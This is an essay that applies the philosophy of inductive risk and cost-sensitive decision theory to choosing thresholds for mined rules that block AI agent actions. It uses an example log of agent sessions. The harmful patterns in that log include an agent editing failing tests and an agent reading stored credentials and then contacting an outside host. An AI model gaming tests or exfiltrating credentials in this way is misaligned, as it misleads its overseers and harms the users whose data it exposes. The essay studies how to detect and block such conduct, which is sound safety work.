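Inductive risk is the chance of being wrong when accepting or rejecting a claim. Carl Hempel introduced the term in 1965, but the best-known argument about it is older. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, reasoned as follows:

1. Scientists accept and reject hypotheses as part of their work.
2. No amount of evidence proves a hypothesis completely.
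3. To accept one, a scientist must therefore decide that the evidence is strong enough.
4. How strong it has to be depends on how serious a mistake would be.
5. That is an ethical question, so scientists make ethical judgments as part of their work.

Rudner compares a drug that may contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient with a batch of belt buckles that may be defective. We would want much stronger evidence to accept that the drug is safe than to accept that the buckles are sound. Statistical tests also require a decision about how strong the evidence must be, and Rudner quotes a textbook passage saying there is "nothing sacred" about the usual significance levels. Webb's tests of mined rules start from one of these levels, 5%.

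A mined safety rule rests on the hypothesis that a pattern is dangerous enough to block. Discarding the rule has the same effect as rejecting that hypothesis. Discarding a rule wrongly means missing harms, while keeping one wrongly means blocking things that should be allowed.

Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, extended the argument to decisions that scientists make before they accept or reject a hypothesis. One example is a 1978 study of dioxin, a pollutant, by toxicologists at Dow Chemical. Pathologists examined the same slides of rat livers in 1978, 1980 and 1990, and reported different numbers of tumours each time. In 1990, seven experts settled their disagreements about some slides by majority vote. Counting borderline cases as harmless makes dioxin look safer and may endanger the public, while counting them as cancer may impose needless costs on industry. Reviewers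 who label agent sessions face the same choice with borderline sessions, and whoever later sets the threshold sees only the labels.

Douglas also notes that researchers seldom choose a significance level by arguing about errors. They usually follow the tradition of their field or the settings of their software. An engineer who keeps a mining tool's default threshold may likewise make no conscious judgment about harms. But the default still sets a balance between missed harms and wrong blocks, and it may have been chosen for analyzing grocery purchases.

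### Reporting probabilities instead

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied that scientists should report the probabilities of hypotheses instead of accepting or rejecting them, and let the people who act on them weigh the consequences. Suppose tests make it probable that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus. The probability may be high enough to justify vaccinating a pet monkey but too low to justify vaccinating a child. The vet and the doctor can both use that probability, but a single verdict of "safe" or "unsafe" wouldn't suit them both.

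A vendor that mines safety rules and supplies them to many customers is in a similar position. A hospital and a game studio may run the same agent but suffer very different losses from stolen credentials. On this view, the vendor should send both customers the evidence (six harmful sessions out of eight) and let each choose its own thresholds.

But a miner that deletes candidates reports no probability for them. Apriori never counts the full credential pattern, so neither customer learns that there is a decision to make. Jeffrey's reply therefore can't justify a miner's thresholds, though it is a good reason to change the software. VEPA comes closer to what the reply requires because it keeps failed rules on file. But no miner could list every possible combination of conditions, so someone still has to decide which ones to report.

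Rudner had anticipated the reply and argued that reporting a probability means accepting the hypothesis that the probability has that value. Jeffrey answered that scientists needn't accept that hypothesis either, but admitted that his view had serious difficulties. For instance, it needs a satisfactory theory of how evidence determines probabilities, and it doesn't resemble ordinary science, where textbooks list Maxwell's equations as laws without saying how probable they are.

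Scholars still dispute Rudner's argument. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees with critics that it is flawed but defends its conclusion for scientists who advise policymakers. MacGillivray rejects the argument as applied to risk assessment. Hicks, Magnus and Wright (2019), in *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values*, concede that MacGillivray's criticism defeats some versions of the argument, but maintain that research involves trade-offs that no formal method can resolve.

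The dispute matters less for safety rules than for scientific laws. Jeffrey's main objection is that nobody can foresee all the uses of a scientific law, so nobody can say how much harm a mistake would do. A blocking rule in one company's system has a single use, so the company can estimate the harm from each kind of mistake.

### Inductive risk in machine learning

Karaca (2021), in *Values and inductive risk in machine learning modelling*, applies the argument to programs that sort cases into two classes. The training data don't determine how much each kind of error should count, so the developer has to decide. In one example, a bank trains a model to approve or reject loans. If it cares more about security than about winning customers, it gives more weight to approving a bad loan than to rejecting a good one. A bank with the opposite priorities would get a different model from the same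 data. If the developer sets no weights, both errors count equally.

Sterkenburg points out in *Values in Machine Learning*, a draft from December 2025, that some design choices can be justified by accuracy alone, without a judgment about harms. Restricting a learner to a simple class of models, for example, makes it provably more likely that its results will hold for new cases. But turning such principles into a working program always requires further choices that accuracy alone doesn't settle.

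This distinction helps when setting minimum support. In Webb's method, a search through 66 million patterns justified a minimum of four harmful cases, because with fewer a rule could too easily be a coincidence. Apart from the choice of a 5% limit, this reason is purely statistical, and it doesn't justify a minimum of 50. Someone who wants 50 needs another reason, such as the time it takes to review rules, and then has to weigh that time against the harms that would be left without a rule.

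### The confidence at which blocking pays

Let W be the cost of a wrong block and H the cost of a missed harm. If a share c of the sessions with a pattern are harmful, the average cost per session is:

- if the system blocks the pattern: (1 − c) × W
- if the system allows it: c × H

Blocking is cheaper when c × H is greater than (1 − c) × W, which simplifies to:

c > W / (W + H)

The right-hand side is the break-even confidence. The formula also works in reverse. If an operator enforces every rule above a certain confidence and no others, we can calculate the costs that would make this the best policy:

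| Minimum confidence | Judgment it implies |
|---|---|
| 1% | A missed harm is 99 times as bad as a wrong block |
| 10% | A missed harm is 9 times as bad as a wrong block |
| 50% | The two errors are equally bad |
| 70% | A wrong block is 2.3 times as bad as a missed harm |
| 90% | A wrong block is 9 times as bad as a missed harm |

A minimum of 90% guards only against interrupting work. The minimum precision that F1 imposes on a new branch can be read similarly, except that it changes as the rules improve.

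Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, give an equivalent result for any model whose probabilities are accurate. They also show that judging a model by its accuracy treats both kinds of error as equally bad. In criminal sentencing, that would equate wrongful imprisonment with wrongful release. Yet when they had a language model review 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences, accuracy was the most common measure at two of them.

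The formula assumes, among other things, that a block prevents the harm. If the agent finds another way to do the same damage half the time, blocking saves only half of H, and the break-even confidence rises. The formula also assumes that the confidence in the log will hold for future sessions. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026) lists conditions that together justify this kind of inference from a test score. The test data must be independent of the model and contain enough independent samples from the same population as the future cases. A rule's confidence fails the first condition if the miner calculated it on the same log where it found the rule.

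W also depends on what the system does when a rule fires. Suppose the system asks a person to approve each file deletion instead of blocking it, and each check counts as 0.02 units of harm. Checking the 2,000 deletion sessions in the example log would add 40 units of harm and could prevent 300. Checking the 5,000 test-editing sessions would add 100 units and prevent at most 90. The evidence for a rule may therefore be strong enough to justify a check but not a block.

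### Why minimum support has no such reading

No ratio of W to H corresponds to a minimum support. To see why, consider the total gain from a rule, which is the harm it prevents minus the cost of its wrong blocks. For each harmful session it stops, a rule with confidence c also stops (1 − c) / c harmless ones, so:

gain = support × (H − W × (1 − c) / c)

The part in brackets is positive if confidence is above break-even and negative if it is below. Support only multiplies it, so more support makes a good rule better and a bad rule worse, but doesn't change whether a rule is good or bad.

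A minimum support could still make sense if each rule had a fixed cost, such as the staff time for reviewing and maintaining it. The operator would then keep a rule only if its gain exceeded that cost. For rules with 75% confidence against ordinary harms of 1 unit, with W at 0.2, a minimum support of 50 implies a fixed cost of about 47 units per rule. For credential theft, at 10,000 units, the same minimum implies a fixed cost of about 500,000 units, more than eight times all the harm in the example log. On these grounds, the minimum should fall as severity rises, so a single minimum support for both kinds of harm is hard to defend.

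### The verdict on the example log

In the example log, a wrong block counts as a loss of 0.2 units. The break-even confidence is 16.7% (0.2 / 1.2) for ordinary harms and 0.002% (0.2 / 10,000.2) for credential theft.

| Pattern | Confidence | Break-even confidence | Cost of wrong blocks | Harm prevented | Should the system block it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| File deletion | 15% | 16.7% | 340 | 300 | No, but it is close |
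| Test editing | 1.8% | 16.7% | 982 | 90 | No |
| Reading credentials, then contacting an outside host | 75% | 0.002% | 0.4 | 60,000 | Yes |

The earlier thresholds, a minimum support of 50 and a minimum confidence of 10%, kept exactly the wrong rule. They removed the only rule worth enforcing and kept the one against file deletion, which covers 75% of the harmful sessions but only 0.5% of the harm. The total costs show how much this matters:

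| Rules enforced | Missed harm | Wrong blocks | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60,394 | 0 | 60,394 |
| File deletion only | 60,094 | 340 | 60,434 |
| All three | 4 | 1,322 | 1,326 |
| Credentials only | 394 | 0.4 | 394 |

Mining with those thresholds leaves the company slightly worse off than having no rules. Enforcing all three rules would be wasteful, but it would cost about a fortieth as much as relying on the file-deletion rule.

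The verdict on the credential rule is very secure. After correction for a search through a billion patterns, the lower bound on the rule's confidence is about 1%, which is still 500 times the break-even value. The verdict on file deletion could easily change. If reviewers had labelled 40 borderline deletions harmful instead of harmless, the rule would prevent slightly more harm than it caused (340 units against 332).

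### When people disagree about the costs

The most obvious objection to this method is that nobody knows the right value of H. People will disagree about whether a credential theft is really 10,000 times as bad as a lost file. But they often don't need to agree. A rule pays whenever H / W is greater than (1 − c) / c, so each rule has its own break-even ratio:

- Credentials: a missed harm must be at least a third as bad as a wrong block.
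- File deletion: it must be at least 5.7 times as bad.
- Test editing: it must be at least 55 times as bad.

A manager should enforce the credential rule whether they think a credential theft is as bad as ten wrong blocks or a million. For file deletion, they only need to decide whether a harmful deletion is worse than about six unnecessary interruptions, which is much easier than deciding how bad it is in absolute terms.

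Medical researchers use a similar approach, called decision curve analysis, which Vickers and Elkin introduced in 2006. As Flores and colleagues explain, it calculates a test's net benefit at a range of thresholds instead of assuming one correct set of costs. For a safety rule and a threshold t:

net benefit = (harmful sessions stopped − harmless sessions stopped × t / (1 − t)) / all sessions

The factor t / (1 − t) is the ratio W / H that the threshold implies, so it converts wrong blocks into an equivalent number of missed harms. Multiplying the results by 200,000 gives the net number of harms that each rule prevents in the example log:

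| Pattern | t = 1% | t = 5% | t = 10% | t = 15% | t = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| File deletion | 283 | 211 | 111 | 0 | −125 |
| Test editing | 40 | −168 | −456 | −776 | −1,138 |
| Credentials | 6.0 | 5.9 | 5.8 | 5.6 | 5.5 |

Each rule's net benefit reaches zero when the threshold equals the rule's confidence. At a threshold of 10%, the table shows a far higher net benefit for the file deletion rule than for the credential rule. This comparison is misleading because net benefit counts every harm as equally bad. A safety team should therefore calculate it separately for each level of severity.

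The range of thresholds should be realistic. The Brier score, a common score for probability forecasts, in effect averages a model's results over every possible ratio of the harm from a false alarm to the harm from a missed case. Assel and colleagues objected in 2017 that this includes ratios no doctor would consider. Flores and colleagues respond with a version that averages only over a plausible range, such as thresholds from 5% to 20% for a lymph-node biopsy. The equivalent for safety rules is to ask several people for their highest and lowest plausible H / W. A rule that does more good than harm across the whole range needs no further argument about the ratio, and one that does so nowhere in the range can be dropped.

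### Very large costs and accumulating blocks

If H is large enough, the formula can justify almost any rule. When H is 10,000 units, it justifies blocking a pattern that leads to credential theft as rarely as once in about 50,000 sessions. Thefts were more frequent than that across the whole log, so by the formula, blocking all 200,000 sessions would be better than having no rules, even with a loss of 39,920 units.

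A rule should get credit only for the harm that cheaper rules leave unguarded, so it is a mistake to compare it only with doing nothing. Enforcing the credential rule alone lowers the total cost to 394 units. Blocking everything else as well would cost another 39,920 units to prevent the remaining 394.

That doesn't solve the problem of harms that nobody has observed. Jeffrey explains that if a goal is worth enough, it can be rational to pursue it even with a 0.1% chance of success. Pascal's wager, the argument that an infinite reward makes it rational to bet on God, is a familiar example. In the same way, someone who guesses a large enough H can defend a rule that has hardly any evidence behind it.

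Suppose employees propose 100 rules, each against a different imagined disaster that would do 10,000 units of harm. Each rule would stop 0.5% of harmless sessions, which loses about 200 units over the length of the log. If the rule's author guesses that the disaster has a 3% chance of occurring in that time, the rule appears to prevent 300 units of harm, so it passes. But if the rules fire independently, together they would stop 39% of harmless sessions, losing about 15,700 units. If the guesses are ten times too high, the rules together prevent only 3,000 units of harm.

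The real loss would probably be greater still, because W is unlikely to stay at 0.2. People may not mind losing a few minutes once a month, but if a filter stops two sessions in five, they may switch it off, which would also disable the credential rule.

One remedy is to require evidence as well as a high H. The credential rule easily passes Webb's significance test, but the 100 imagined disasters have no cases to test. The operator could at least require a specific account of how each of them would happen. Another remedy is to limit total wrong blocks, for example to 1% of harmless sessions, and give priority to the rules that prevent the most harm per wrong block.

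Some people worry instead that the formula isn't cautious enough. *Fragility-aware Classification for Risk Characterization and Robust Learning* (2025) argues that average loss is the wrong measure for rare catastrophes because it is risk-neutral. The formula counts one harm of 10,000 units the same as 10,000 harms of one unit, although a company might survive the small harms and not the large one. An operator can allow for this by raising H for harms it couldn't recover from.

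A more extreme approach is the minimax rule, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst result of allowing a session is a theft, and the worst result of blocking it is a short delay, so the rule would block every session. Jeffrey considered minimax far too cautious as a general policy. Some situations may call for such caution, but the paper notes that we lack an account of which ones.

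### Who sets the number

The people who choose a threshold often don't bear the harm. Wrong blocks annoy a company's own staff, who complain immediately, while stolen credentials may belong to customers who don't know a threshold exists. Suppose 0.6 units of the harm from each file deletion fall on the company and 0.4 on its customers. If the company counts only its own losses, its break-even confidence rises from 16.7% to 25%. It would then discard a rule with 20% confidence, even though the rule would benefit the company and its customers taken together.

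In Karaca's loan example, too, the bank sets both costs. An applicant whom the model wrongly rejects matters only as lost business.

Stating openly how harms are weighed lets customers dispute the weighing, even though they don't get a vote. A customer learns very little from "minimum confidence 16.7%". The same policy can be stated as "We block an action if we expect at least one harmful case for every five harmless ones", and a customer can then object that one lost file is worse than five delays. For Rudner, being objective includes being precise about which value judgments an inquiry contains. People who ignore these judgments still make them, but "intuitively, unconsciously, haphazardly".

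### Outright limits

Some industries set risk thresholds, which limit how likely a harm of a given severity may be, instead of relying only on a comparison of costs. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) surveyed these limits in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* to see how AI companies could use them. In US aviation, failures that would prevent a plane from continuing to fly and land safely should occur no more than once in a billion flight hours. For UK nuclear plants, a risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and a risk below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable.

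Between two such limits, many industries require operators to make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable". Operators must keep reducing it until the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Koessler and colleagues report that critics call this principle vague and blame it for excessive caution.

In the example log, the company might decide that more than 10 credential thefts per million sessions is unacceptable. The log contains 6 in 200,000 sessions, or 30 per million, so the agent couldn't run without protection against them, whatever that protection cost. For ordinary harms, the company might adopt the middle principle and treat a cost as grossly disproportionate if it is more than three times the harm prevented. It would then enforce the file-deletion rule, which costs 1.1 times as much as it saves, and drop the test-editing rule, which costs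 11 times as much. The simple cost formula rejected both rules, so choosing between these principles is a judgment about harms.

Koessler and colleagues say that setting a limit involves three such judgments: how to weigh harms against benefits, how much the cost of reducing a risk should matter, and how to deal with uncertainty. The third includes deciding how many false alarms to accept for each danger missed, so people who set a limit still have to settle the question addressed by W and H. There is also no agreed answer to copy. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, the acceptable probability ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion per year, depending on the industry and country.

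The total harm a limit permits also depends on whether it applies to each danger separately or to all of them combined. The US space industry once had separate limits of 30 in a million for each of three dangers during a rocket launch, and later replaced those with a combined limit of 100 in a million. If a company applied its limit of 10 thefts per million sessions to each of ten patterns separately, it would permit 100 thefts per million sessions in total.

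Fixing a limit in advance makes it harder to decide afterwards that whatever risk the system poses is acceptable. But it also gives companies a reason to produce low risk estimates. Because estimates of AI risk are still unreliable, Koessler and colleagues recommend that limits inform decisions without determining them. They consider regulators the most legitimate choice to set the limits, and mention public consultation as one way to involve others.

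They also suggest using risk limits to set thresholds for things that are easier to measure, such as an AI system's capabilities. A safety team can set minimum support the same way. A limit of 10 thefts per million sessions corresponds to two in a log of 200,000 sessions, so the team can't discard a pattern with three or more recorded thefts unless something else guards against it. Even patterns with one or two thefts need attention, because together they could exceed the limit. A minimum support of 50 would allow each discarded pattern to cause up to 49 thefts, or 245 per million sessions.

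## Methods that keep rare and severe cases

Lowering the minimum support for every rule would keep the credential pattern, but it would also admit many coincidences and minor harms. Other methods lower the threshold only for certain patterns, or rank patterns by something other than frequency. Some methods designed for rare cases still miss the credential pattern, because its two actions are common and only their combination is rare.

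### A separate minimum for each condition

Liu and colleagues gave each condition its own minimum support, which they calculated as follows:

minimum for a condition = β × the condition's frequency, or a fixed floor if that is higher

The user chooses the floor and β, a number from 0 to 1. A rule has to meet the lowest minimum among its conditions and outcome. With β at 0, only the floor matters, so the method is the same as ordinary mining. Liu and colleagues report that users were usually satisfied with a β of 0.25.

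With a floor of 5 sessions, the minimums in the example log are:

| Condition | Sessions | Minimum at β = 0.25 | Minimum at β = 0.015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contacting an outside host | 30,000 | 7,500 | 450 |
| Editing a failing test | 5,000 | 1,250 | 75 |
| Reading stored credentials | 4,000 | 1,000 | 60 |
| File deletion outside the working folder | 2,000 | 500 | 30 |
| Harmful | 400 | 100 | 6 |

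Every safety rule includes "harmful", the rarest condition here, so at β = 0.25 every rule needs 100 harmful sessions, twice the uniform minimum of 50. The file deletion rule passes with 300, but the test editing rule fails with 90 and the credential rule fails with 6.

In this log, β is therefore the share of all recorded harms that a rule must account for. The credential rule accounts for 1.5% of them, so it survives only if β is at most 0.015 and the floor is at most 6. Whoever sets these two numbers is choosing what to ignore. *Unsupervised Rare Pattern Mining* (Koh and Ravana, 2016) similarly criticizes the method because the user's β determines what it discovers.

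They also describe a method by Yun and colleagues that does not use β. It divides a rule's support by the frequency of the rule's rarest condition. In the example log, the divisor is always 400, the number of harmful sessions, so the ranking is the same as for ordinary support.

An engineer can instead set the minimums by hand to account for severity. Suppose reading credentials gets a minimum of 5 sessions because of the damage it could do, and every other condition gets 50. Reading credentials then passes in combination with harm (6 sessions) and with contacting a host (8 sessions). Contacting a host and harm also occur together in only 6 sessions, which is below their minimum of 50. Apriori would therefore discard the triple, but Liu and colleagues' algorithm keeps it as long as the pairs that include the condition with the lowest minimum have passed. This method keeps the credential rule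 only because someone suspected in advance that reading credentials could be dangerous.

The method needn't be slow. On a dataset with 55 items and 700 transactions, a β of 0.25 and a floor of 1% left 8.5% as many combinations as a uniform minimum of 1%, and the search was much faster. On artificial data with 100,000 transactions, the search took about as long as with a uniform minimum, because most of the time went on reading the data. In *An Improved Frequent Pattern-Growth Approach to Discover Rare Association Rules*, Kiran and Reddy (2009) avoid repeated passes over the data by storing the transactions in a tree. They also drop items that can't be part of any rule that passes, which saves time without losing any of those rules.

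### Mining only rare combinations

Another approach is to search only for rare combinations. Fournier-Viger, in *Introduction to Rare Itemset Mining*, explains why listing every combination below a minimum support is useless. In an example with five products and four customers, 32 combinations are possible. If the minimum support is two customers, 20 of them are infrequent, including 8 that nobody bought. The number of combinations doubles with each added condition, so a log with 200 conditions has about 10⁶⁰ combinations.

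One method reports only minimal rare combinations, which are rare although all their parts are frequent. The shopping example has just two. In the example log, with a minimum support of 50, three of them occur at least once: reading credentials and contacting a host, reading credentials and harm, and contacting a host and harm. Apriori already counted and discarded these pairs, so saving them takes almost no extra work. The list doesn't include the full credential rule, since its parts are rare too, but the listed pairs would lead an analyst straight to that rule.

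A realistic log would produce a much longer list, and most of it would be harmless or coincidental. Koh and Ravana describe a system for detecting suspicious website use that flags a rare pattern only if it recurs in several periods. This requirement removes some coincidences, but it is another frequency threshold.

Apriori-Inverse, an algorithm by Koh and Rountree, uses only rare conditions, those that each appear in fewer sessions than a set maximum. With a maximum of 1,000 sessions, the only condition left in the example log would be "harmful". The maximum would have to exceed 30,000 sessions to include contacting a host, and it would then exclude no conditions.

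High-utility rare itemset mining has the same problem. It first runs Apriori-Inverse and then keeps the results with the highest value, so it would drop the credential pattern before taking the pattern's harm into account.

Some methods set no minimum support and look for conditions that usually occur together. These methods would discard the pair of reading credentials and contacting a host, because only 8 of the 33,992 sessions that did either did both. Koh and Ravana point out that one such method misses any rule in which two conditions reliably predict a third only in combination, such as the credential rule.

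It helps more to search only for rules that end in harm. A system called Dense-Miner does this and also requires each rule to have higher confidence than every shorter version of it. For the credential rule, the best shorter version blocks everything and has a confidence of 0.2%, so the improvement is 74.8 percentage points. But adding the irrelevant condition "on a Tuesday" would have raised the rule's confidence by another 25 points by chance, so this requirement doesn't replace Webb's significance tests.

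### Adding up severity instead of counting

High-utility mining selects combinations of items by their total value instead of by the number of transactions that contain them. In an example from *Beyond Frequency* (2019), a customer buys three units of one product at $12 each and five of another at $1 each, so the pair is worth $41 in that transaction. The miner adds up the pair's value over all transactions that contain both products and keeps the pair if the total reaches a minimum.

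Total value lacks the property that makes Apriori fast. Adding a product reduces the number of matching transactions but adds that product's value to each of them, so the total can rise. The miner therefore can't safely discard a combination with a low total value, because it may be part of a larger combination with a high one.

*A one-phase tree-based algorithm for mining high-utility itemsets from a transaction database* (2019) describes the usual remedy. The miner adds up the full value of every transaction that contains a combination, including products outside it. This sum is at least as high as the value of the combination or any extension of it, and it never rises as the combination grows. If the sum is below the minimum, the miner can discard the combination and all its extensions. A combination that passes may still have a low value, so the miner must also calculate its exact value.

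Safety rule mining can avoid most of this extra computation because the severity of a harm belongs to the whole trace rather than to a particular action. If a pattern's value is the total severity of the harmful traces that contain it, adding a condition can only remove traces from the sum. A miner can therefore skip every extension of a pattern whose total severity falls below the threshold, as it does with support.

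In the example log, the credential pattern now ranks first with 60,000 units, followed by file deletion with 300 and test editing with 90. With a minimum of 1,000 units, only two actions remain after the first pass: reading credentials and contacting a host, each with 60,000 units. The miner then has only one pair to check, which is less work than mining by support.

The shortcut fails if the miner subtracts wrong blocks too early. Suppose each theft counted as only 500 units. Blocking every session that contacts a host would prevent 3,000 units of harm but cause 5,999 units of wrong blocks, for a net loss. A miner that discarded this action would never find the full credential pattern, which has a net gain of almost 3,000. The miner should therefore prune by the harm prevented and subtract wrong blocks only at the end.

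Some companies may prefer to assign severity to what the agent touched, such as a customer database or a password. A session that exposes two secrets may then be only as severe as one that exposes the more valuable secret. *High-utility itemset mining for subadditive monotone utility functions* (2018) shows that pruning still works for such scores, where adding an item never lowers the total and a combination scores at most the sum of its items' scores.

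The main weakness of total severity is that a single session can create a rule. If one session counts as 10,000 units, every combination of its conditions passes a minimum of 1,000, just as it would with a minimum support of 1, so the miner also needs a test of the evidence. Errors in severity also matter more than errors in counting. If a reviewer typed 10,000 instead of 1 for one file deletion, that pattern's total would rise from 300 to 10,299.

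### Weighting and resampling

Decision trees and other programs that estimate the probability of harm have a related problem called class imbalance. Only 0.2% of the sessions in the example log are harmful, so if a program counts every error equally, detecting those sessions reduces its total error very little.

Cost weighting makes each session count in proportion to the cost of misjudging it. In the example log, a theft counts as 10,000, any other harmful session as 1 and a harmless one as 0.2. The tree then labels a leaf "harmful" if more than half of its weight comes from harmful sessions. For file deletion, the harmful share is 300 out of 640, or 47%, so the tree allows it. The tree also allows test editing, where the share is 8%, but labels the credential pattern harmful because its share is almost 100%. The cost formula gave the same verdicts, because harmful sessions hold more than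 half of the weight exactly when confidence is above break-even. Weighting also affects which splits the tree makes, so it can produce a credential leaf that an unweighted tree would not have.

Resampling changes the data instead. van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022), in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, describe three common ways to give a dataset as many positive cases as negative ones:

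- Random undersampling discards cases from the larger group. In the example log, it would keep all 400 harmful sessions and about 1 in 499 harmless ones.
- Random oversampling repeats cases from the smaller group, so each harmful session would appear about 499 times.
- SMOTE, which Chawla and colleagues introduced in 2002, creates artificial cases. It takes a harmful case, finds the most similar harmful cases (usually five), and places a new case at a random point on the line between the original and one of these neighbours.

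Undersampling would almost certainly discard both harmless credential sessions, which are the only evidence that the pattern is sometimes safe. Oversampling keeps all the data, but the copies it adds, like VIPER's resampled states, provide no new evidence.

SMOTE creates new cases by interpolating between existing ones, so it works best with measurements such as age or blood pressure, where a point between two patients may describe a plausible third. Interpolating between a file deletion and a credential theft would combine parts of both without describing a plausible event. A pattern with fewer than six harmful sessions also has too few neighbours of its own kind, so SMOTE would mix it with other harms. Variants of SMOTE handle yes/no conditions, but they can't supply the missing cases.

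Like the balanced weights that scikit-learn's guide recommends, none of the three takes severity into account.

### What resampling does to probabilities

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match what happens, so that about 10% of the sessions to which it gives a 10% risk turn out to be harmful. Balancing the classes destroys this match. In the example log, it multiplies the odds of harm for every pattern by 499:

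| Pattern | Confidence in the log | Average confidence after balancing |
|---|---|---|
| Reading stored credentials, then contacting an outside host | 75% | 99.9% |
| File deletion outside the working folder | 15% | 98.9% |
| Editing a failing test | 1.8% | 90.1% |

An engineer who saw only the balanced data would conclude that editing a failing test is nearly always dangerous.

Van den Goorbergh and colleagues tested this with logistic regression, a standard method for estimating probabilities. They ran 2,000 simulations in each of 24 scenarios. When 1% of cases were positive, the typical model trained on balanced data overstated the odds by a factor of at least 90, close to the factor of 99 by which balancing raises them. The models got no better at discrimination, which is usually measured by AUC, the probability that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one.

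They found the same in data on 3,369 women with ovarian tumours, 20% of which were malignant. The AUC was 0.79 to 0.80 with or without balancing. But the balanced models overestimated risk so much that using them to choose patients for treatment at a cutoff of 30% or higher would have done more harm than treating nobody.

Later studies mostly confirm this, with exceptions that matter for decision trees. Carriero, Luijken and colleagues simulated six learning methods in *The harms of class imbalance corrections for machine learning based prediction models* (2024, published in a journal in 2025). On average, balancing did not improve calibration for any method, and adjusting the probabilities afterwards often failed to repair the damage. But when only 2% of cases were positive, balancing improved discrimination for two of the methods, including random forests, which average many decision trees.

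*Tipping the Balance* (Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison on ten clinical datasets covering 605,842 patients. AUC typically fell by between 0.002 and 0.01. Calibration usually got worse, sometimes drastically. One model predicted undiagnosed diabetes, which 4% of people in its data had. Undersampling left its AUC at 0.83 but raised its Brier score, the average squared error of its probabilities, from 0.027 to 0.184. Giving everyone a risk of 4% would have scored 0.038.

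Zewen Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, partly disagrees. In tests on five datasets with random forests and a related method, SMOTE raised average AUC from 0.850 to 0.867 and raised calibration error, the average gap between predicted and actual rates, only from 0.052 to 0.061. Liu considers this a good trade. Recalibrating the SMOTE models on separate data cut the error to between 0.021 and 0.025, but this also lowered AUC to 0.848 or less, erasing the gain from SMOTE. Liu didn't recalibrate the models trained without SMOTE, which might have done just as well with recalibration.

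Liu agrees that undersampling is dangerous. In a dataset with 70 negative cases for every positive one, it raised calibration error from 0.008 to 0.395. Liu attributes this to the small training set of about 50 cases, because another sample of that size did equally badly. But that sample was also balanced, so the comparison can't separate the effect of size from that of balancing.

Weighting the classes equally, without changing the data, raised calibration error only to 0.058 in Liu's tests. The error may rise more for a single small tree, because in a leaf with both harmful and harmless sessions, counting each harmful one 499 times raises the leaf's harmful share as much as copying it 499 times.

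In all four studies, at least 1% of cases were positive, five times the rate in the example log. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues doubt that the problems would suddenly disappear at lower rates, but none of the studies measured how large the effects would be there.

### Moving the threshold instead

Balancing the classes often only makes a model raise more alarms. By default, most programs predict "harmful" when the predicted probability of harm is above 50%, which rarely happens if harm is rare. Lowering this cutoff has much the same effect as balancing. In the ovarian data, the model trained on unbalanced data detected 31% of malignant tumours at a cutoff of 50%. Balancing the data or lowering the cutoff to 19% raised this to between 69% and 75%, and both increased false alarms by a similar amount.

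In the example log, balancing raises a pattern's confidence to 50% if it was originally 0.2%, the base rate. Blocking at 50% after balancing therefore blocks every pattern with a lift above 1. By the cost formula, this threshold is right only if a missed harm is 499 times as bad as a wrong block. The right ratio is 5 for ordinary harms and 50,000 for credential theft, so balancing is too strict for ordinary harms and too lenient for credential theft. With balancing, the company would enforce all three rules, at a total cost of 1,326 units instead of 394.

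With a calibrated model, the company can choose the cutoff openly and change it later without retraining. The company also needs a separate probability for each level of severity. A model that predicts only "harmful" gives the same score to a 5% risk of credential theft, which justifies a block, and a 5% risk of a lost file, which doesn't.

A lower cutoff can't recover a pattern the model never separated from the rest. If pruning merges the credential leaf with its neighbour, the merged leaf contains 198,000 sessions with a 0.05% risk of harm, and the only choices are to block or allow them all. Weighting can help here because it affects how the tree grows. An engineer can grow the tree with cost weights, then use the original log to calculate the real share of harmful sessions in each leaf and apply the cost formula to that share. Ideally, the calculation should use sessions that weren't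 used to grow the tree.

### Choosing a measure of success

Like the fully pruned tree, a rule set that never fires is 99.8% accurate on the example log. Accuracy is therefore useless for comparing rule sets here, and the other common measures also rank them badly:

| Rules enforced | Accuracy | Share of harmful sessions caught | Precision | F1 | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.8% | 0% | Undefined | 0 | 60,394 |
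| File deletion only | 99.1% | 75% | 15% | 0.25 | 60,434 |
| All three | 96.7% | 99% | 5.7% | 0.11 | 1,326 |
| Credentials only | 99.8% | 1.5% | 75% | 0.03 | 394 |

F1 is highest for the file-deletion rule, which has the highest total cost. Precision is highest for the credential rule, but it would still be highest if each theft cost only one unit.

Measures that cover every possible cutoff remove the need to choose one, but researchers disagree about which measure to use. AUC is the area under the ROC curve, which plots the share of harmful sessions caught against the share of harmless sessions blocked. The main alternative is the area under the precision-recall curve, which plots precision against the share of harmful sessions caught.

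Suppose a model scores each session by the confidence of its pattern. In the example log, its AUC is 0.987, but the area under its precision-recall curve is only 0.14. The lower figure better reflects the problem of false blocks, since catching 99% of the harmful sessions would mean that 94% of blocks were wrong. Andersen and colleagues advise caution about AUC for this reason when events are rare, and report both measures. In one of their datasets, on low blood sugar in intensive care, AUC rose from 0.88 to 0.91 with undersampling, while the precision-recall area fell from 0.22 to 0.19.

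But the precision-recall area depends heavily on the base rate, so it is hard to compare between logs. Random guessing scores about 0.002 in the example log and 0.5 in a log where half the sessions are harmful. One of Andersen and colleagues' models has a precision-recall area of 0.97 but an AUC of only 0.70, apparently because it predicted survival and 92.6% of the patients survived.

The precision-recall area also gives more weight to patterns with high confidence. If the model misses the credential pattern, the area falls by 0.013. If the same six thefts came from a pattern with 600 sessions instead of 8, blocking it would still be worthwhile, because it would prevent 60,000 units of harm and cause 119. But missing it would lower the precision-recall area by less than 0.001. AUC would fall by 0.007 or 0.008 in both cases. A team that chose models by precision-recall area could therefore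 neglect severe dangers that only occasionally lead to harm.

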